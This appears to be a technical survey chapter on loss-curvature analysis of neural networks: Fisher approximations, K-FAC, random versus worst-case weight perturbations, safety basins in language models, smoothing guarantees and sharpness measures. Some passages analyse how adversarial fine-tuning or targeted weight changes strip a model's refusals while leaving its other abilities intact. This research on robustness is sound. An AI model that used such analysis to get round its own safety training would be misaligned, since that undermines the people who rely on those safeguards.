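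Showing that a change in a model's outputs makes a skill worse requires a further assumption. M. Springer and colleagues assume that the original model's answers already follow the ideal distribution for every skill. Any change in the answers then makes the skill worse, and the drop in the log-likelihood of ideal answers equals the KL divergence. They call this assumption idealized and stronger than necessary. If a real model sometimes complies with harmful requests, changing its outputs could also make it safer.

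Rewording is a more ordinary problem. If a weight change turns "I can't help with that" into "I'm sorry, but no", the KL divergence rises even though the model is as safe as before. To address this, one could sort the answers into refusals and everything else, then compute the Fisher matrix of this two-way outcome. This matrix never has higher curvature than the full matrix along any direction. But a person or another model would have to sort the sampled answers.

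### Approximations

A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its part of $F$ has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Researchers who want more than a few products $Fv$ have to simplify $F$.

The crudest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number per weight, and ignores all interactions between weights. In the first section's two-weight model, the curvature matrix has 2.02 in both diagonal entries and 1.98 in both entries off the diagonal. The curvature is 4 when the weights move together and 0.04 when they move in opposite directions. The diagonal approximation gives 2.02 for every direction, so it misses this hundredfold difference.

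A block-wise approximation keeps the interactions within each layer or module and discards those between them. It can find a sensitive direction inside one layer but not one that depends on changing the weights of several layers together. Granziol and Juarev found that layers separate only weakly in a trained model's Hessian, so the approximation may miss sensitive directions that span layers.

Blocks are still too large to store, so M. Springer and colleagues flatten each module's gradient and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that uses random signs. The nonzero eigenvalues of an average of terms $gg^\top$ depend only on the dot products between the gradients $g$, and the projection preserves these dot products to within about 2% of the product of the gradients' lengths. With only 100 gradients, one could skip the projection and get the same eigenvalues from the 100 ×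 100 table of dot products.

The projection is less faithful for testing whether a given weight change points into the sensitive subspace. For a matrix with 16.8 million weights, an unrelated change has on average 0.0006% of its squared length in a subspace spanned by 100 gradients. Compressing the change and the gradients to 4,096 dimensions raises that average to 100/4,096, or 2.4%. This increase of about 4,000-fold in the overlap expected by chance can hide an overlap that is small but far above chance in the original space.

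### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps an approximation to every interaction within a layer. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it to speed up training. A layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $s = Wa$. The log-probability's slope with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$, where $g_i$ is its slope with respect to the layer's output $s_i$. The entry of $F$ for two weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is thus the average of $g_i a_j g_k a_l$. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of two averages:

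$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\; \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l] = B_{ik} A_{jl}$$

$A$ is the covariance of the activations and $B$ is the covariance of the gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean. The approximation is their Kronecker product $B \otimes A$, which contains every product of an entry of $B$ and an entry of $A$. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, $A$ and $B$ together have 34 million entries. Multiplying each eigenvalue of $B$ by each eigenvalue of $A$ gives all 16.8 million eigenvalues of the Kronecker product.

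For a small example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Half of the prompts produce the activations $(2, 0)$ and half produce $(0, 1)$, so $A$ has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each output is the logit of a separate yes-or-no answer. Whatever the prompt, the model says yes with probability 0.5 to the first question and, independently, 0.9 to the second. The average squared gradient at each output is $p(1-p)$, so $B$ has 0.25 and 0.09 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The curvatures along the four weights are:

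| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| To output 2 | 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 | 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 |

These values are exact because the gradients' sizes do not depend on the activations. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) points out that K-FAC in effect assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. Suppose instead that the model is 99% sure of the first answer when the activations are $(2, 0)$ and undecided when they are $(0, 1)$. The true curvatures along the first output's two weights are then 0.02 and 0.125. K-FAC averages the gradients over both kinds of prompt and gives 0.26 and 0.065, which reverses their order. Real models are also more confident on some inputs than others, so a K-FAC ranking is worth checking against a few exact products $Fv$.

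Software also introduces errors. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) wrote the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* partly because some of them had been unable to test their own K-FAC code fully. They warn that standard loss functions combine the loss with a scaling factor. For example, PyTorch's mean squared error divides by the number of output dimensions as well as the number of examples. Omitting a factor leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but rescales every eigenvalue, which matters when comparing the sharpness of two behaviors in absolute terms.

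### True and empirical Fisher

The most consequential choice is where the answers come from. The true Fisher matrix averages over answers sampled from the model. The empirical Fisher uses the same formula with a fixed answer $y_n$ for each prompt $x_n$, usually the label in a dataset:

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)^\top$$

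The labels in the empirical Fisher do not come from the model's own distribution, so it is not a sample-based estimate of $F$, although it looks like one, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. The names add to the confusion. Statisticians often call the true matrix "empirical" because it uses a sample of inputs, and some machine-learning papers call the empirical one "the Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues also list K-FAC variants that use the empirical Fisher, including the one in *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues, 2018).

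The empirical Fisher and the true Fisher can differ even in logistic regression with a single weight and an input of 1. If the fixed answer has probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to the weight is $1-p$, and the slope for the other answer is $-p$. The empirical Fisher is the square of the first slope, $(1-p)^2$. The true Fisher averages both squared slopes, weighted by the probability of each answer, which gives $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$.

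| Probability of the fixed answer | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

With two possible answers, the Fisher information and its empirical version are equal when the model gives the label in the data a probability of 0.5. As that probability approaches 1, both shrink, but the empirical version shrinks much faster. When the probability is below 0.5, the empirical version is too large. Because the probability varies between examples, the empirical version gives extra weight to the examples the model fits worst, and this can change which directions appear most sensitive.

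Kunstner and colleagues reject two common defenses of the empirical Fisher. One is that it is formally a kind of Gauss-Newton matrix, which is true if the softmax counts as part of the network and only the logarithm is left in the loss. But a Gauss-Newton matrix normally approaches the Hessian as the fit becomes perfect, and this one goes to zero instead.

The other defense of the empirical Fisher is that it converges to the Fisher when the model fits well. This requires a model that can represent the true distribution of answers and has seen enough data to find it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two matrices are close. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the models that couldn't represent the true distribution classified at least 85% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for the model that could, but their empirical Fisher was far from the Fisher.

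How much this matters for language models depends on the fixed answers. Web text is unpredictable, and a well-trained model's next-token probabilities roughly match how often each token follows, so the actual next token can reasonably replace one sampled from the model. This substitution works poorly when the fixed answers are refusals written by another model, or examples that the model being measured was trained on until it assigned them probabilities of nearly 1.

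The last problem arises in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). They derive the true safety matrix from the KL divergence but measure the empirical one, with refusals as the fixed answers. After they trained a model to refuse, the empirical matrix's largest eigenvalues fell about 100-fold in most layers, and they concluded that the safety geometry had become flatter. The 100 refusals they measured came from the training set. In the logistic example, raising the fixed answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the empirical Fisher 100-fold and the true Fisher only about fivefold. The model's growing confidence in the refusals could therefore account for much of the drop, though not for the differences between layers that they also report.

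The remedy is to sample one answer per prompt from the model. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher for the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sampled answers this way to compute K-FAC matrices for a seven-billion-weight language model from about 20 million tokens, so they needed no labels.

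An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. At $p = 0.99$, on average 99 of 100 samples contribute 0.0001 each and the other contributes 0.98, so nearly all of the true value comes from the rare answer. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that the rare answer never appears, and the estimate is then 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher would give. For a model that refuses almost every harmful request, a small sample could likewise miss most of the curvature. $F_{\text{out}}$ avoids this problem for a single token because it averages exactly over the whole vocabulary, but there are too many possible whole responses to average over exactly.

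### Why low rank needs a control

Averaging $gg^\top$ over $N$ gradients $g$ gives a matrix that maps any vector $v$ to a linear combination of those gradients. If $v$ is perpendicular to all of them, the result is zero. The matrix therefore has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights there are. With 100 gradients for a layer of 16.8 million weights, at least 99.9994% of the eigenvalues are zero, regardless of how the network behaves.

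M. Springer and colleagues estimated their safety matrix from 100 safe completions. If each completion supplied one gradient, the estimated matrix could not have had a rank above 100, whatever the behavior. Taking a separate gradient for every token would raise this limit, as would averaging exactly over all possible answers. Martens gives the limit for exact averaging as $N$ times the rank of $F_{\text{out}}$, and for a language model that rank can be nearly the size of the vocabulary. K-FAC can make the rank misleadingly high. From 100 samples, $A$ and $B$ can each have rank 100, so their Kronecker product can have 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues, most of which come from the independence assumption.

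The way the nonzero eigenvalues decline can still be informative. If 100 gradients were equally long and mutually perpendicular, each eigenvalue would be 1% of the total. A much larger first eigenvalue could mean that the behavior is concentrated in a few directions, but one odd example could also cause it. If one of those gradients were ten times as long as the others, its eigenvalue would be about half of the total. Refusals that all begin with the same few words would also raise the first eigenvalue because their gradients would be similar, and the same would probably happen with any other stock phrase.

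Guo and colleagues compared their safety matrix with one from 100 science questions, which controls for sample size but not for the repetitiveness of refusals. A set of harmless prompts with equally repetitive answers would control for both. Another check is to increase the number of prompts, $N$. If 90% of the curvature lies in 30 directions for 100 prompts but in 300 directions for 1,000 prompts, the apparent dimension mostly reflects the sample size. A third check is to measure how much of the squared gradient norm from new prompts falls in the subspace found with the old ones.

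Another way to test a subspace is to see whether it helps a network learn new tasks. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija and colleagues, 2026) built networks that adapt to new regression tasks by adjusting their weights. Some versions restricted the learned pattern of adjustments to the top Fisher eigenvectors, and others restricted it to randomly chosen directions. The Fisher version was the most robust overall, and the random version fell behind in the deeper network. This suggests that the top eigenvectors carried task-relevant information, at least in networks far smaller than a language model.

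### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The Fisher matrix of a dataset is the average of the matrices for its individual prompts. Suppose each of a million prompts has a private direction with curvature 100 that affects no other prompt, and all of them share one direction with curvature 1. In the average, each private direction has a curvature of 0.0001, so it looks 10,000 times flatter than the shared one. A step of length 0.1 along a private direction changes the model's output on that prompt by a large KL of 0.5, but raises the average KL across the dataset by only half a millionth.

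Merullo and colleagues use this effect to explain why directions involved in reciting memorized text have low curvature across a dataset, even though memorized examples are individually sharp. Averaging lowers the curvature along each private direction but preserves the total across them. The paper's statement that these directions "largely cancel" isn't strictly correct, because no prompt's Fisher matrix has negative curvature to cancel another's. In the example, the private directions together hold 99% of the trace, so they would account for 99% of the expected damage from random noise.

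The same dilution affects any behavior that is rare in the data. If one in 10,000 everyday prompts is a harmful request, a direction that matters only for refusals will look 10,000 times flatter in a matrix computed from those prompts than in one computed from harmful requests alone.

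## Random directions compared with worst-case directions

Rounding errors and hardware noise don't depend on a network's structure, so they do about as much damage as a change in a random direction. An attacker who flips chosen bits in memory looks for the worst direction, and training can unintentionally move the weights in a bad one. We can predict the damage in both the random and worst cases from the curvature matrix $M$, but we use different features of its spectrum for each.

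Where the slope is zero, a step of length $r$ does damage equal to $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2$ times the directional curvature, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A random direction counts them all equally on average, and the worst direction is the eigenvector with the largest one. The damage is therefore

$$\text{random: } \frac{r^2}{2n} \sum_i \lambda_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \frac{r^2}{2}\, \lambda_{\max}$$

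The damage from a worst-case step and the average damage from a random step both grow with $r^2$, so their ratio, $n\lambda_{\max} / \sum_i \lambda_i$, is the same at every step length $r$. To do equal damage on average, a random step has to be longer than a worst-case step by a factor of the square root of that ratio.

A network with a million weights might have ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest 0.001. The ten large ones add up to 1,000 and the 999,990 small ones to about 1,000, so the average is 0.002. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00001 in a random direction and by 0.5 in the worst one, a ratio of 50,000. A random step must be about 22.4 long, 224 times the length of the worst-case step, to raise the loss by 0.5.

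Random damage and worst-case damage can also change independently. In this example, setting all the small eigenvalues to zero would halve the random damage without changing the worst case. Replacing the ten eigenvalues of 100 with a single one of 1,000 would make the worst case ten times as bad but leave the random damage the same.

Meterez and colleagues measured two power-law exponents. With one, the largest eigenvalue is 78,000 times the average, so a random step has to be about 280 times as long as a step in the worst-case direction to do equal damage. With the other, the largest eigenvalue is 5.8 million times the average, and the random step has to be about 2,400 times as long.

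All this assumes that the gradient is zero. A behavior that training did not minimize can have a nonzero gradient $g$. A step of length $r$ along $g$ then changes the behavior by $r\|g\|$, while a random step of the same length typically changes it by only $r\|g\|/\sqrt{n}$ and is as likely to improve it as to harm it. In a million dimensions, the step along $g$ changes the behavior 1,000 times as much as a typical random step.

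### Measuring the two extremes

The usual random protocol adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and reruns the benchmark. In high dimensions this is almost the same as taking a step of fixed length in a random direction, because the length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and varies between draws by only about $0.7\sigma$, however many weights there are. For 7.6 billion weights and $\sigma = 0.003$, the length is 261.5, give or take 0.002.

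The damage doesn't vary much between draws either, as long as many eigenvalues contribute to it. In the quadratic approximation, its standard deviation relative to its mean is $\sqrt{2\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \,/ \sum_i \lambda_i$. This ratio is 22% in the million-weight example and about 8% for seven billion weights with $\lambda_i = c/i$. A few draws are therefore usually enough to estimate the average damage, but not to find the worst case.

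Adding equal noise to every weight can disturb some layers much more than others. If the weights are typically 0.1 in size in one layer and 0.001 in another, noise of 0.001 is 1% of the first layer's weights but as large as the second's. Layer normalization (here a way of scaling the noise, not the network component of the same name) gives the noise in each layer a fixed ratio to the norm of that layer's weights. At a ratio of 5%, the two layers would get noise of about 0.005 and 0.00005. Filter normalization does the same separately for each filter of a convolutional network, or for each neuron's incoming weights. When the noise has one scale $\sigma_\ell$ per layer, the expected damage is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, M_\ell$, where $\mathrm{tr}\, M_\ell$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$ for that layer. The choice of scaling changes how much each layer contributes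 to this sum, so two studies with different scalings can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Researchers use projected gradient ascent to look for the worst direction. They fix a length $r$ and start from a random $v$. Then they compute the gradient of the loss at $\theta + rv$, add a multiple of it to $v$, scale $v$ back to length 1, and repeat until the loss stops rising. If the loss is quadratic and has no slope at $\theta$, the gradient at $\theta + rv$ is $rMv$, so every round amplifies the parts of $v$ that lie along high-curvature eigenvectors. In the million-weight example, a random start has 0.001% of its squared length in the ten sharp directions. Multiplying it by $M$ once raises that share to 99.999%. Real spectra have many eigenvalues close to the largest, so the search takes more rounds.

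The worst-case direction at one step length $r$ can be far from the worst-case direction at another. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 along one axis and a curvature of 100 along another. For steps shorter than 0.01, the worst direction is exactly along the first axis. For longer steps it turns toward the second axis, and at a length of 0.1 it is within six degrees of that axis.

Gradient ascent can also get stuck, so the damage it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound needs a proof, and *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves one for feed-forward networks. The proof limits the change to each weight, with a separate limit $\epsilon$ for each layer, instead of the total length of the change. If only the last layer changes, the margin between two classes shifts by at most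 $2\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. With 4,096 inputs all equal to 1, this bound is $8{,}192\epsilon$, and an attacker reaches it by raising every weight of one class by $\epsilon$ and lowering every weight of the other by $\epsilon$. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the margin by about $91\epsilon$.

For a change in an earlier layer, the bound also includes a factor for each hidden layer between that layer and the output. This factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the hidden layer. If a row has 4,096 weights, each with absolute value 0.02, the sum is about 82. Ten such layers would multiply the bound by about $10^{19}$, making it useless for a deep network of that width. The true worst case lies between the largest change found by ascent and the bound, and for large models the gap between them is very wide.

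In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues compared random and worst-case directions using eigenvectors instead of ascent. One step cut VGG-11's accuracy from 91% to 13%, and the network then labeled most images as automobiles. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, a thousand random steps of length 1 lowered accuracy from 98% to between 97.2% and 97.6%, while a chosen step within the same distance lowered it to 70%. In VGG-11, fewer than one direction in 10,000 had an eigenvalue above the threshold they set for vulnerability. They estimated that the average damage is at most about that fraction of the worst-case damage.

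### Basins and cliffs in language models

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for language models in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an early version of the basin study discussed in the first section. They perturbed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 and tracked their results on four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for safety.

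Along random directions, the curves were flat near the trained weights and then rose steeply, as an earlier study had found for safety. The MMLU basin was the widest in every model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the MMLU basin, while the coding basin was narrow. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the MMLU basin. So models lose their abilities in different orders under random noise, and safety isn't always among the first they lose.

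Two features of the plots limit such comparisons. Chen and colleagues rescaled each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, so equal heights on two curves can represent very different changes in the original scores. Also, a safety test based only on refusals cannot distinguish a model that carries out harmful requests from one that noise has reduced to producing incoherent text, so the edge of a "safety basin" may just be where the model stops making sense.

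Chen and colleagues saw nearly identical curves for different random draws and backed this up with a hypothesis test. If a share $q$ of all directions were bad, the chance of drawing $N$ directions and hitting none of the bad ones would be $(1-q)^N$. A hundred good draws in a row would therefore show with 99% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of directions are bad, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 459 draws. Because this supports a claim about most directions, they call the result the "most-case" landscape. But no feasible number of random draws would reveal how bad the worst direction is. In the million-weight example, a random step would almost never have even 0.01% of its squared length in the ten sharp directions.

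For the worst case, they used projected gradient ascent to find perturbations of the same length as the random noise. In all three models, all four scores were already at their worst at the smallest step plotted, so the curves overlap. This is strong evidence that the scores drop sharply in the worst-case direction, but it doesn't show how small a step causes the drop. Finding the ratio of random to worst-case length would require steps small enough to lower the scores only partway.

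The simultaneous collapse is also weaker evidence of a shared geometry than it looks. The easiest way to raise almost any loss by a large amount may be to stop the model from producing coherent text, which would make it fail every benchmark. Smaller steps, which damage one behavior before the others, would be more informative.

#### Directions that fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning directions should fall between random and worst-case directions, since they are neither chosen at random nor chosen to break the model. Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after three kinds of fine-tuning, scaled each difference to the length of the random noise, and plotted benchmark scores along the resulting lines.

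| Fine-tuning | Data | Benchmarks along the line |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" | The official long-context version, trained on data like the original | Wide basin, much like a random direction |
| "Normal" | One epoch of Alpaca, a public instruction set | Narrower and sharper |
| "Adversarial" | Ten steps on AdvBench | Rapid loss of all capabilities |

They use "benign" more narrowly than usual. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, so their "normal" run also counts as benign fine-tuning under the definition in the first section, and its direction was clearly worse than a random one.

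The authors report that along the adversarial line, the model ended up responding only with phrases like "Sure, here is" and gave no factual answers. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, describes adversarial fine-tuning as moving along "nearly worst-case directions".

This does not follow from the plot alone, because the line extends far beyond the fine-tuned model. A run that moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by a length of 10 would end at about 0.0001 on a horizontal axis that reaches 0.03. The collapse further out shows what would happen if the run kept going 260 times as far. At its actual end point, a model can have lost its refusals and still be good at mathematics. It must have kept most of its abilities for its answers to harmful requests to be useful. Such a model has moved in a direction that harms safety but has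 little effect on other abilities, unlike a direction that destroys everything. Running all four benchmarks at the end point would distinguish the two cases, as would measuring the angle between the fine-tuning direction and the one that ascent found.

### What a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits the damage in every direction, including the worst. The method is randomized smoothing, which researchers first used to certify classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Instead of the model itself, consider copies of it with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the weights, and let $p(\theta)$ be their average score on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

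$$p(\theta') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(p(\theta)\big) - \frac{\|\theta' - \theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$. Nothing about the network enters the formula except its average score under noise.

The reported width of Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin is $\sigma = 0.003$. If the average score is 0.9 and the weights move by 0.003, or one $\sigma$, the theorem guarantees an average score of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - 1) = \Phi(0.28) = 0.61$. A simpler version, in which the score falls by at most $0.4\,\|\theta' - \theta\|/\sigma$, guarantees only 0.50. The table gives the stronger bound for other cases.

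| Distance moved | Average noisy score 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.015 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.23 |

The noise has a length of about 260 in this model, so the model tolerates a random displacement of that size. But the guarantee that follows from the theorem is mostly lost at a displacement of 0.01, which is tiny in practice. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Moving just 600 of the 7.6 billion weights by one such step produces a displacement of 0.003.

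The theorem cannot be improved without further assumptions, because its formula is exact in a simple case. Suppose a network works perfectly on one side of a flat boundary in weight space and fails completely on the other. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the network works, and its standard deviation is 0.003 no matter how many other directions the noise has. If the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, 90% of noisy copies work. Moving the weights 0.003 toward the boundary reduces this to 61%, as the formula predicts. The whole noise vector has a typical length of 260, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times 0.003, and the same factor separated random steps from steps along the gradient.

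The bound is a lower limit on the score, and it holds for any direction, even one chosen maliciously, as long as the displacement is small enough. Real networks are probably much less fragile than this one, and a fine-tuned model can still perform well at a distance where the bound is close to zero.

The floor also applies only to the average score over noisy copies, so whoever runs the fine-tuned model has to add the noise. If someone who has downloaded the weights leaves it out, the guarantee no longer applies. To get from the average to a single noisy copy, Chen and colleagues subtract a term proportional to the steepest rate at which the score can change with the weights. That rate has no finite value if the score jumps when an answer flips from right to wrong. Even for a smooth score, nobody can bound the rate for a neural network, and smoothing was meant to avoid needing that bound.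 A weaker guarantee about single copies still holds. If the average is 0.9, for example, at most one copy in five can score below 0.5.

Estimating $p(\theta)$ also takes many samples. The last column of the table looks much better than the first, but establishing an average of at least 0.99999 with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 consecutive successes on independent draws.

The guaranteed distance would grow in proportion to the basin's width. Chen and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise on the weights and report that widening the basins fivefold was easy. By the formula, a fivefold $\sigma$ increases the distance at which 0.61 is guaranteed from 0.003 to 0.015, and the length of the tolerated noise grows to about 1,300.

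To second order, the average loss under noise is the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the trace of the Hessian. Training on noisy copies therefore penalizes average curvature. It may also lower the largest eigenvalue, but this isn't guaranteed. In the million-weight example, it could halve the penalty by flattening only the 999,990 directions that were already nearly flat. A wider basin along random directions is good evidence of better tolerance to rounding and other untargeted noise. The worst direction is worth measuring again with ascent after such training.

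### Random steps that improve a task

Gaussian noise can also improve a model's performance on a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured the fraction of perturbed copies that beat the original on a given task by at least some margin $m$, which they call the solution density. The solution density rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most perturbations helped. Perturbations that did very well on one task tended to do badly on others, and this tendency was also stronger in larger models.

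This seems to contradict both the idea that the trained weights sit near a minimum and the flat basins that Chen and colleagues found. The slope term resolves most of the conflict, because pre-training flattens the average loss over all the data, and the gradients of individual tasks can cancel in that average without being zero. Gan and Isola make the same point about flat minima. The basins can look flat because a change of a few points is hard to see on a curve that runs from full ability to none.

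To first order, noise changes a task's score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. Curvature also lowers the score by a nearly constant amount. If the standard deviation is 2 points and curvature lowers the score by 1 point, then roughly 31% of random steps improve the score, but only about 0.13%, or seven in 5,000, improve it by 5 points or more.

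Gan and Isola turned this into a training method, RandOpt. It draws up to 5,000 perturbations, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote over their answers to each new question. Without gradient steps, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods at equal training compute, but it needs 50 answers per question, while the standard methods normally use one. It was much less effective when it used only the best perturbation.

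Part of the gain was superficial. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in a format the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

Picking the best of thousands of copies also selects partly for luck. If noise changes 40 of 200 answers in each copy, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the best of 5,000 copies will appear to gain about 12 percentage points on those 200 questions without being any better. Accuracy on new questions doesn't have this bias, and the reported gains hold up there. But those gains alone don't show that each of the 50 copies is an expert.

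In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the effect depends on weight space. They first reproduced the gains, raising OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 66.6% to 90.8% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Perturbing only one component of the first transformer block recovered at least 85% of that gain.

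They then left the weights unchanged and instead added a random number to the logit of each vocabulary entry. Each copy of the model had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every question and token. After the same selection and voting, this raised the model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbed weights with the same number of tries. On most reasoning tasks, changing the logits worked as well as perturbing the weights, or better. For strong models, ordinary sampling of several answers followed by a vote was often enough without selection, but weaker models needed the selection step to filter out bad copies.

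Another of their baselines, a "model soup", tests the slope explanation by averaging the weights of several models into one. If the selected perturbations all had a useful component along the same gradient, averaging would preserve it and cancel most of the unrelated noise, so the soup should be at least as good as a typical member. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the soup gained 1.8 points on Countdown and lost 1.3 on MATH-500. A common direction of improvement therefore explains little of the 24-point gain on Countdown. Most of it seems to come from having many different answers to vote on. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights, but that these gains don't require it.

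Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, provide a reason to think that some single-model improvements are real and easy to reach. They studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix. A layer with input $z$ then produces an extra $\Delta W z$, which they split into a part that is the same for all inputs and a part that varies:

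$$\Delta W z = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Training only a constant vector for each layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, these vectors contain about 40,000 numbers in total.

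Random weight changes have a similar effect on the model's internal state, adding roughly the same random vector for nearly every input. With a random $\Delta W$, the shifts for individual inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their mean, but that mean had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with the trained shift. Random search over weights is thus roughly a search over these shifts, which have tens of thousands of dimensions instead of billions. A few thousand guesses then have a better chance of including one that helps, provided the model can nearly do the task already. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the same random search on networks without pre-training stayed near zero at every size.

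## Sharpness measures and what they leave out

A Hessian has one eigenvalue per weight, so comparing all the eigenvalues of two trained models is hard. Researchers often instead summarize the loss near the trained weights with a single number, called sharpness. Sharpness has several definitions, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### What each measure summarizes

The simplest measures are the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the Hessian $H$, for the worst direction, and its trace, for random ones. Both describe only very short steps. Two other measures use steps of a chosen size $\rho$:

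$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \rho^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \delta)\big] - L(\theta) \qquad\quad S_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta)$$

$S_{\text{avg}}$ is the expected rise in the loss under random noise, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest rise within a ball around the weights. For small $\rho$ at a minimum, these are the random and worst-case damage from the previous section, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_{\max}$. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that the contribution of a nonzero gradient $g$ averages to zero in $S_{\text{avg}}$ but dominates $S_{\max}$ when $\rho$ is small. A small-radius $S_{\max}$ can therefore reflect curvature in one model and the remaining gradient in another whose training ended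 earlier.

The symbol $\rho$ also has two meanings. In $S_{\max}$ it limits the length of the whole perturbation, while in $S_{\text{avg}}$ it sets the size of the noise on each weight.

$S_{\max}$ is the basis of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. At each training step, SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along the gradient, to $\theta + \rho g / \|g\|$, which approximates the worst point in the ball. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

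The approximation amounts to a single step of the gradient ascent described in the previous section. The step's direction depends on the current weights, and at an exact minimum the gradient is zero and gives no direction. To measure sharpness rather than train with it, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a more careful ascent, which typically converged within 20 steps.

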